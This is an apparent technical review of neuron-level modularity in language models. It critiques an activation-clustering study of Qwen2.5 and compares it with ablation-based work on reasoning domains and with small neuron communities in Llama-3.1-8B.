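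Without the balance score, a single such prompt could ruin the result. Suppose one prompt has a z-score of 3 on every neuron of the 7B model, and we want two modules. We can put this prompt in a module with all neurons except one, and put the remaining neuron in a module with the other 6,999 prompts. The first block contains 530,431 entries of 3. The second has only 6,999 entries, and they add up to −3 because the neuron's z-scores must add up to zero. The mean over both blocks is

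$$\xi = \frac{3 \times 530{,}431 - 3}{530{,}431 + 6{,}999} = 2.96$$

This is far higher than any $\xi$ that Yu and colleagues report, but the partition reflects only that one prompt is unusual. The balance score rules this partition out because $B$ is about 13,800, compared with 928 million for two modules of equal size. A balanced partition would therefore have a higher $\mathcal{L}$ even if its $\xi$ were only 0.0001.

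Balance also corrects for less extreme differences between prompts. An additive null model would subtract each prompt's average z-score from its column. If every module has $N/K$ of the $N$ neurons, the total subtracted inside the blocks is $N/K$ times the sum of the column averages. That sum is zero because the whole matrix averages zero, so the subtraction makes no difference. For neuron groups of equal size, maximizing activation modularity is therefore the same as maximizing the additive version of Barber's score. The balance score thus replaces the missing chance term, but only to the extent that the groups are equal in size.

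### How far the objective imposes equal sizes

The highest possible balance score for $N$ neurons and $M$ prompts is

$$B_{\max} = \frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{M}{K} = \frac{NM}{K^2}$$

This follows from two standard inequalities. The harmonic mean of the block sizes is at most their geometric mean, which is the geometric mean of the $|U_k|$ times that of the $|S_k|$. Those two geometric means are at most the corresponding arithmetic means, $N/K$ and $M/K$. The maximum occurs only when all modules have the same number of neurons and the same number of prompts.

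For five modules, IterD reached 96% of this ceiling on the 1.5B and 3B models and 98% on the 7B model. In the other nine cases it reached 95% to 97%. We would expect a 4% shortfall if the neuron groups typically differed from their average size by 20% and the prompt groups were all the same size, or if both kinds of group typically differed from their average size by about 14%.

There is no obvious reason a language model should use about as many neurons for ethics as for coding. If one function used 2% of the neurons and another used 40%, this objective would tend to hide the difference by adding unrelated neurons to the first function's group and splitting the second function across groups.

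The same pressure toward balance applies to prompts. The data contain about 1,000 prompts from each category, and each of 20 modules gets about 350, so a typical category has to be split among about three modules. This affects how to interpret one of the paper's main findings, that functions form a hierarchy. In the 3B model, Yu and colleagues found one writing module when they used ten modules, and three when they used 20, for creative, formal and professional writing. "Algorithmic programming" was likewise replaced by more specialized modules, such as "code analysis and debugging" and "software and system programming". The model may well distinguish these kinds of text, but balance would force such splits even if the divisions within a category were arbitrary. Yu and colleagues compare the modules' names and their positions on a map of the neurons, but they do not report how many neurons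 in the three writing modules came from the earlier one, which would test the hierarchy more directly.

### Why more modules give incomparable scores

We can't use $\mathcal{L}$ to choose the number of modules. Going from 5 to 20 modules divides the upper bound on $B$ by 16, so $\mathcal{L}$ falls even if every module fits better. $\xi$ has the opposite problem of rising with $K$, because a neuron matched to fewer prompts can have a higher average on them.

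We can convert $\xi$ into a number that doesn't have this problem. If the groups are equal in size, a neuron's correlation with membership in a module (1 for prompts in the module and 0 for the others) is its mean z-score on those prompts divided by $\sqrt{K-1}$. The average correlation between a neuron and its own module's prompts is therefore about $\xi/\sqrt{K-1}$. For the 7B model this gives:

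| $K$ | $\xi$ | $\xi/\sqrt{K-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.870 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 1.008 | 0.23 |

The fit is practically the same at every $K$. The values for the two smaller models are also nearly constant, at about 0.24 for the 1.5B model and 0.26 for the 3B model. These scores give no evidence that the models have a natural number of modules.

The correlation is also modest. If a neuron has a correlation of 0.23 with its module, whether a prompt belongs to the module accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The other 95% is variation among prompts inside the module or among prompts outside it. Some neurons must fit their modules much better than this and others worse, but Yu and colleagues report only averages.

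Their main picture of the modules is a heatmap for the 7B model with $K = 10$, which shows the mean activation of each group of neurons on each group of prompts. The diagonal, where each group meets its own prompts, is bright, and the rest is mostly pale or blue. They interpret the low values off the diagonal as minimal interaction between modules. But standardizing the neurons makes each neuron's z-scores add up to zero, so if the groups are equal in size and the diagonal averages 0.70, the other cells must average −0.08. The low values would appear even if every neuron contributed to every kind of prompt and was only somewhat more active on one of them.

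Multiplying $\xi$ by $B$ also has an odd effect when $\xi$ is negative. A higher balance score then makes $\mathcal{L}$ worse, which pushes the search toward less equal modules. The best partition never has a negative $\xi$, because with equal groups one can always re-pair neurons and prompts so that $\xi$ is at least zero. A random starting partition could have one, and the appendix allows random starts. All the reported values are positive, and the lowest is 0.001, for spectral clustering on the 3B model with five modules.

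### Noise, gradients and modules

Searches for high modularity can find groups in random networks, so IterD might also find them in random activations. Yu and colleagues report no test on shuffled data, but a rough calculation suggests that independent noise would score very low. Suppose the 530,432 neurons of the 7B model were unrelated, with roughly normal activations. With five modules, a neuron's mean over 1,400 prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.027, and the highest of five such means would be about 0.03. Choosing the groups of prompts as favorably as possible could not raise $\xi$ much above 0.05. The actual value was 0.445, so the neurons share real patterns.

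Shared patterns need not form modules, though. Suppose prompts vary continuously in one property, such as length, without forming clusters. Half of the neurons have a correlation of 0.6 with length and the other half −0.6. We could split the prompts into five equal groups by length, assign the first half of the neurons to the longer prompts and the other half to the shorter ones, and give what is left over to the middle group. Assuming normal distributions, $\xi$ would be about 0.46, slightly higher than the real model's 0.445.

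A single scale can't explain all the results, because with 20 equal modules it would give at most 0.48, and the real value was 1.008. Several scales together might reach that value, since each group of prompts could then be extreme in a different direction. A good control would therefore use artificial data with the same correlations between neurons as the real data, but without clusters. Shuffling each neuron's activations would remove the correlations too, so a higher value on the real data than on the shuffled data would only confirm that the neurons are related.

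### What the choice of prompts does

The modules also depend on which prompts the researchers collect, because the mix of prompts affects the neurons' z-scores before the search begins. For example, if one seventh of the prompts are code, as in this study, a neuron with an activation of 1 on code and 0 on everything else has a z-score of 2.4 on code. The same neuron, with the same activations, would score 1 if half the prompts were code and 9.9 if 1% were.

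Making the modules equal in size strengthens this dependence. If half of the prompts were code, about five of ten modules would have to cover code. Yu and colleagues avoided such an extreme result by balancing their seven categories, but that balance reflects their choice, not how people use the models or what the models learned.

They also excluded every prompt that fitted more than one category. A request to translate a poem or to explain the grammar of a legal text might have activated several modules at once, and pairing each group of neurons with one group of prompts works worst for prompts like these. Excluding them makes the remaining prompts easier to separate and probably makes the modules look more independent than they are in ordinary use.

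### Naming the modules

To find out what a module does, Yu and colleagues selected the prompts with the highest mean activation on its neurons. They put the selected prompts for all modules into one request and asked a language model what each set had in common. In an example with five modules, the answers were:

- instructions that give a language model a task and a persona
- short, direct queries
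- text in languages other than English
- creative writing and storytelling
- programming problems of the kind set in competitions

Yu and colleagues conclude that all the modules correspond to interpretable functions, and that programming, mathematics and writing appear at every $K$. However, the names describe only the top-ranked prompts, and a language model asked for a common feature will usually suggest one. The paper reports no test of whether a module's name predicts which new prompts activate it.

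At least two of the five names describe the form of the text more than a function. The group for short queries may be a side effect of the averaging. The average over a short prompt is more likely to be extreme, and any opening tokens that all prompts share have more weight in it. Some neurons could therefore have their highest values on short prompts regardless of what the prompts ask for.

Yu and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the 3B model's neurons, on which programming, mathematics and science lie close together. They describe this as the spatial arrangement of functions. Neurons in a language model have no location beyond their layer, so the map presumably shows how similar their activations are. Unsurprisingly, groups based on activations form connected regions on such a map.

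### Which layers the modules occupy

The layers give more independent information, because IterD does not use them. For ten modules in the 3B model, which has 36 layers, Yu and colleagues found these patterns:

| Module | Where its neurons are concentrated |
|---|---|
| Information retrieval and direct queries | Layers 1 and 2 |
| Mathematics and physics | Layers 15 and 32 |
| Algorithmic programming | Layer 23 |
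| Role-playing | Layer 26 |
| Writing | Spread over the middle layers |
| Translation and linguistics | Fairly even throughout |
| One of the non-English modules | Early and late layers, few in the middle |

They conclude that simple functions rely on early layers and complex reasoning on later ones. The last pattern fits a hypothesis from earlier research that models convert other languages into a form closer to English, then convert the result back at the end.

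Each layer has 11,008 neurons, and every neuron must belong to a module. If one module contains many of a layer's neurons, fewer are left for the others, so the ten patterns are not independent. We would also expect a concentration in the first two layers if the module for direct queries reflected short prompts, since early layers respond mostly to individual tokens and their positions.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The neurons most important for formal, physical and social reasoning were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but each type of reasoning relied on largely different neurons. Only the neurons for language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, were also common in early layers. The two results don't directly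 contradict each other, because Han and colleagues studied larger models and selected neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their activity. A neuron in an early layer can respond strongly to a type of prompt but have little effect on the answer.

### A causal test on other groups

Yu and colleagues did not switch off any of their modules, which is the main gap in the evidence from Qwen2.5. Their results show that groups of neurons are more active on certain prompts, but not that the model depends on those neurons to process them. A mathematics module might contain neurons that merely react to digits, and the classifier would still recognize math prompts from their activity.

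Han and colleagues did run such a test, though on groups they defined by task. They collected 46 tasks in four domains and wrote each problem in two versions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in activation between the versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the greatest estimated effect.

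Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by their shared neurons largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Bhandari and colleagues had grouped skills by the weight matrices each skill relied on and found almost no agreement with categories from cognitive science. A weight matrix contains the weights of thousands of neurons, so specialization among neurons could disappear at that scale.

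Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from the other version of the problem, and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The sizes of the effects differed between domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
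|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, so the groups might reflect words rather than reasoning. To test this, they used GPT-2 as a control, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the larger models. The same objection applies to Yu and colleagues, who have no comparable control for their seven categories.

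This makes it more plausible that language models contain specialized neurons, but it doesn't validate the modules that IterD found. Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance, allowed a neuron to matter for several tasks and left most neurons out. IterD assigns every neuron to a module, so even with 20 modules, each has about 26,500 neurons in the 7B model, or 5% of the total. Switching off that many would probably damage the model's output on all kinds of prompts, making it hard to tell whether the module has a specific function. One could instead ablate only the neurons with the highest mean z-scores on their module's prompts, or look for much smaller groups from the start, as Shilov and colleagues do when they remove always-on neurons and test each group by ablation.

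## Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B, tested by ablation

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire published a search for functional groups in Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off thousands of groups and measured how the model's predictions changed, a test missing from the Qwen2.5 study. They also grouped neurons by attribution, an estimate of each neuron's effect on the next token, and compared these groups with ones based on activation. Most of their groups are tiny, often with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers.

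### From ten million prompts to a network

Half of the ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. Shilov and colleagues added about 470,000 prompts aimed at behaviors already known to depend on few neurons. For each prompt, they calculated every neuron's attribution at the last token and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence on a prediction seems to be spread over more neurons. This selected 150 of the remaining layers' 430,080 neurons for each prompt.

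The scores are absolute values, so a neuron that lowers the probability of the model's top choice counts as much as one that raises it, and a group can contain both kinds.

Shilov and colleagues checked the scores against neurons whose function was already known. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that add numbers. The model also uses this mechanism for questions such as which month is six months after August. It adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer 18 neurons by their average attribution on 256 prompts of each type. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random would include 0.08 of the 28 on average. Attribution is a good guide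 to the neurons that matter, though it missed 11 of them on plain addition.

### How the z-score does the null model's work

The next step links two neurons if they are often in the top five on the same prompts. The weight of a link is a z-scored count, which corrects for how often each neuron appears in the top five. If neurons $i$ and $j$ are in the top five on $f_i$ and $f_j$ of $T$ prompts, and on $c$ of the same ones, the usual form is

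$$z_{ij} = \frac{c - f_i f_j/T}{s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the shared count if each neuron's prompts were shuffled independently.

On average, a neuron is in its layer's top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts. Two such neurons would share 1.2 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Two neurons that are each in the top five on a tenth of all prompts would share 100,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of 285. Shilov and colleagues keep a link only if the number of shared prompts is at least 8 standard deviations above chance ($z \ge 8$). The first pair therefore needs at least 11 shared prompts, and the second about 102,300.

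They also require at least five shared prompts, because two neurons selected only once, on the same prompt, would otherwise have the highest possible $z$, about 3,160.

Modularity subtracts the count expected by chance during the search for groups. The constant Potts model does not, but it is a sensible objective here because the z-scores already subtract that count before the search begins.

The resolution parameter $\gamma$ now acts as a threshold for z-scores. Merging two groups raises the objective if the average weight between their members, with missing links counted as zero, is above $\gamma$. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with $\gamma$ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Because the z-score is the correlation multiplied by about $\sqrt{T}$, these thresholds correspond to correlations between 0.01 and 0.32. With a tenth as many prompts, the same correlations would give z-scores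 a third as large, so suitable values of $\gamma$ depend on the amount of data.

After running Leiden, they removed the 17 always-on neurons and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. Removing neurons after clustering can leave a group disconnected if only an always-on neuron linked two of its parts, and Leiden was designed to prevent disconnected groups. However, a group still has to pass the ablation tests to be accepted.

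### Three ablation tests

The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an ablation. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ is the original probability of token $w$ and $q(w)$ its probability after the ablation. If nothing changes, $D$ is 0. If the model was certain of a word and the ablation cuts its probability to 50%, $D$ is 0.69. A cut to 82% gives 0.20.

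Each test sets neurons to zero at the last token, in a chosen set of layers that contain members of the group:

| Test | Neurons switched off in these layers | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The group | $D \ge 0.7$ |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | $D \ge 0.7$ |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | $D \le 0.2$ |

A group has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. Without the layer necessity test, a group could seem sufficient only because the model didn't need those layers for that prompt.

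Shilov and colleagues try every run of consecutive entries in a group's list of layers. For example, a group with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8 gets six attempts: each layer alone, 2 with 5, 5 with 8, and all three. This finds groups that explain only part of the layers they occupy, but it also gives each group more chances to pass by luck.

Here, a "sufficient" group only has to replace the other neurons in the chosen layers, because all the attention blocks and the feedforward blocks of the other layers keep working. Arora and colleagues use two related measures that cover the feedforward neurons of the whole model. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains after ablating everything outside the selected neurons, and is ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains after ablating the selected neurons themselves, and is ideally 0. Both measures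 are averages over a dataset, while Shilov and colleagues judge each prompt separately.

Setting nearly all the neurons of several layers to zero is an especially unnatural change, which could make layers look more necessary than they are. It should also make the sufficiency test harder to pass, because the group has to preserve the prediction under the same conditions.

### Six neurons for words after "an"

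The most detailed evidence is for the group of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Ablating the six neurons changes the top choice to "crucial", which cannot follow "an".

Of the 20,339 held-out prompts on which the group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". This shows that the group does little else, but not that it works for most uses of "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore took 8,000 other prompts ending in "an" without first checking whether the group passed on them.

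| Neurons switched off in the six layers | Median $D$ | Average change in the top choice's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Before any neurons were switched off, the model's top choice had an average probability of 0.57. Switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Switching off the group also had little effect on a few prompts where the wording already determined the next word, such as "to give you an", which leads to "example".

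Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in the six layers. Perhaps the neurons that remained in the first case pushed the model toward words that the six normally rule out.

To see how the group's six members work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passed and switched off every other neuron in the six layers, apart from the always-on ones. They then tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six members.

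| Members kept | Average $D$ |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but the other five can replace it almost completely. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Ablating the six neurons one at a time instead of together would have wrongly suggested that none of them mattered. The same might happen with the near-copies that dropout produced in digit classifiers.

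Other groups depend much more on one member. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average $D$ for this group from 0.05 to 7.37. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether a group's effect comes from several members or mostly from one.

### What the groups explain

A held-out prompt counts as explained if at least one group passes all three tests on it. These are the shares of about 8.9 million prompts:

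| Largest group allowed | At least 1 layer | At least 4 layers | At least 8 layers | At least 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | 10.3% | 8.7% | – | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | 6.7% | – | 2.5% | – |

(A dash marks a combination that Shilov and colleagues do not give as a number.)

"Explained" means that a group accounts for certain layers' contribution to the prediction, but not necessarily for the whole prediction, especially when the group passes in only one of 32 layers.

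Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort the 5,281 groups found at $\gamma = 256$ that explained at least ten prompts. They gave it example prompts with the predictions before and after ablation, which is better evidence of function than the prompts alone. They warn that the labels may still be wrong or too broad.

| Function | Share of groups | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
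| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of these functions are narrow. One group promotes "each" only when "each other" fits. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress "fractions", and switching them off raised that word's probability from 21% to 74% on one prompt. Some groups contribute to calculations. Switching off a group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 changed the model's answer to 799 = 17 × ? from the correct 47 to 43. The same group helps with division and with converting kilometers to miles.

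Few groups concern grammar, but they explain many prompts because grammatical rules, such as when to use "an", apply in all kinds of text. Ten of the groups found at $\gamma = 256$ explain about 1.5% of all prompts.

### Six resolutions instead of one

No single resolution works for every group. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values, from 0.25 to 2,048, and the best one, 256, explained only 5.7% of the held-out prompts. The best pair, which did not include 256, was 128 and 512, and it explained 8.1%. The six values they adopted explained 10.28%, and all 14 together explained 10.37%.

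They chose the six values using the same held-out prompts on which they measured coverage, which could have made the choice look better than it was. But repeating the selection with only the discovery prompts gave the same six values, and coverage was nearly identical on both sets of prompts.

The partitions only supply candidate groups, so this approach does not need a single best partition or a consensus among them. A poor group at one resolution does no harm if a better one exists at another. A search can also return groups that arise from noise, but they must pass the ablation test on new prompts before they are accepted.

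### Groups from attribution and groups from activation

Shilov and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on one million prompts with eight different scores for choosing the top five neurons in each layer. They tested all the resulting groups on the same 852,263 prompts. As a baseline, they swapped neurons between the attribution groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers. The figures below count the first 10,000 groups, added in the order that covers new prompts fastest.

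| How the neurons were chosen | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient for the model's top choice | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation times the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient for the lead of the top choice over the second | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled attribution groups | 2.91% |
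| Activation times the length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

The five scores that use a gradient do far better than the three that use only activity, probably because the most active neurons in a layer are usually not the ones that control the next token. Neurons with constantly high activations don't seem to be crowding informative ones out of the top five, because standardizing, which removes a constant level of activation, made the result slightly worse.

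This is the most direct evidence so far against using co-activation to find groups that control a model's output. It fits Lange and colleagues' finding that input-side and output-side measures give different groups. Yu and colleagues' modules could therefore accurately describe which neurons respond to which prompts but poorly predict the effects of ablation.

The comparison somewhat favors attribution, because attribution scores and the ablation tests measure nearly the same thing. Both concern how the prediction at the last token changes when neurons are set to zero. Activation might be better for finding neurons that detect a topic or prepare information for later tokens, but these tests would not show it.

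The shuffled baseline consists of neurons that often affect predictions but are grouped in the wrong combinations, so its slight lead over the activation groups doesn't mean that co-activation is no better than chance at deciding which neurons belong together. Testing that would require shuffling the activation groups themselves. Random combinations can pass the test on 2.9% of prompts, probably because a single strong neuron is sometimes enough to explain a layer. Comparing real and shuffled groups over at least four layers would reduce the influence of such cases.

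Keeping only five neurons per layer may further disadvantage selection by activation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, used activation to choose a much larger set. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that this work kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 feedforward neurons that one Qwen model uses for a token in each layer, and left intact a further block that is always in use. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Keeping the few hundred most active neurons per layer can therefore preserve nearly all of a model's performance, even if keeping the top five does not.

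Co-activation can also work better with units other than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. From a handful of prompts, they found sets of co-active features for concepts such as a country and relations such as "capital city". Ablating a set changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and strengthening it produced answers that fitted a different concept or relation. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026) also found communities with recognizable meanings by running Leiden on co-active features in two small Gemma 3 models. Autoencoder features are designed to be active rarely, so activity alone may reveal more about them than about neurons. Deng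 and colleagues also studied chosen concepts, which is easier than searching millions of varied prompts.

The comparison covers only one model, with eight billion parameters. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many of the most active neurons are needed on each token to keep prediction error within a fixed limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Groups of at most 128 neurons might therefore explain less in a larger model, though that study selected neurons by activity and did not look for groups.

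### What the search can miss

The roughly 90% of prompts that remain unexplained may still involve small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues note that the discovery data may contain too few relevant prompts, attribution may miss the right neurons, or Leiden may put those neurons in different groups. They found that the groups depend on both the data and the resolution. They therefore treat 10.3% as the yield of this particular search, not an upper limit.

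Other behaviors may really depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This could be one reason factual recall is rare among the groups in Llama. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may reserve a few neurons for frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as closing a parenthesis. They did not test this, and their method also finds frequent behaviors more easily.

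Using only the last token can also miss part of a computation. For "2+5=", some neurons might process the numbers where they appear, while others add them at the equals sign. The method can find only the neurons that do the adding.

Combining six resolutions partly relaxes the limit of one group per neuron, because a neuron can belong to a different group at each resolution. But these groups may often be larger and smaller versions of each other. Shilov and colleagues suggest methods with overlapping groups as a next step.

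### Broad domains and narrow functions

Han and colleagues list the important neurons for each of their 46 tasks separately and don't use modularity or any other objective to group them, so the same neuron can appear in several lists. Their evidence for four domains was that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons (12.9%, compared with 3.0% across domains), and that ablating one task's neurons reduced accuracy more on other tasks in its domain (25.9 points) than on tasks in other domains (2.5 points).

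Similar wording explains only part of this. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity, the best of four measures reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for clustering by shared neurons. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where the difference between ablation effects inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

The large drops in accuracy depend on the kind of ablation. Swapping in activations from a problem with a different answer pushes the model toward a mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, doing this to the neurons for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points. Setting the neurons to zero, as Shilov and colleagues do, lowered it by 6.2 points, and setting them to their average lowered it by 8.0. These two methods changed accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The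 neurons are therefore still specialized, but the model can often do without them.

The four broad domains could be compatible with the thousands of groups for phrases and grammar, because the two studies differ in scale. Han and colleagues kept between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, enough to contain many of the small groups from Llama. If two tasks each have 2,000 important neurons, an overlap of 12.9% (the shared neurons as a share of all neurons on either list) means they share about 460, so most of the neurons on each list are missing from the other, even within a domain. A domain could consist of many narrow groups, with each task using a different selection and some groups serving several tasks.

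The prompts also differ. In most of Han and colleagues' problems, the next token depends on reasoning, and their method excludes any neuron that behaves the same way in both versions of a problem, including many that handle the shared wording. Shilov and colleagues used ordinary text, in which the next token often depends on a phrase, a grammatical rule or the format. Shilov and colleagues' method also links two neurons only if both matter on the same prompts, so it might never link two that help with different kinds of social reasoning, even though Han and colleagues would assign both to the social domain.

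Larger sets of neurons are less specific to a domain. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons for each task instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating these larger sets lowered accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the smaller sets. This supports the suspicion that ablating one of Yu and colleagues' 20 modules, which also average 5% of a model's neurons, would harm unrelated abilities.

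Han and colleagues' models are also much larger, so running their 46 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B would compare the results more directly. If the domains consist of narrow groups, tasks in the same domain should depend on many of the same groups that Shilov and colleagues found, while tasks in different domains should have few of those groups in common.
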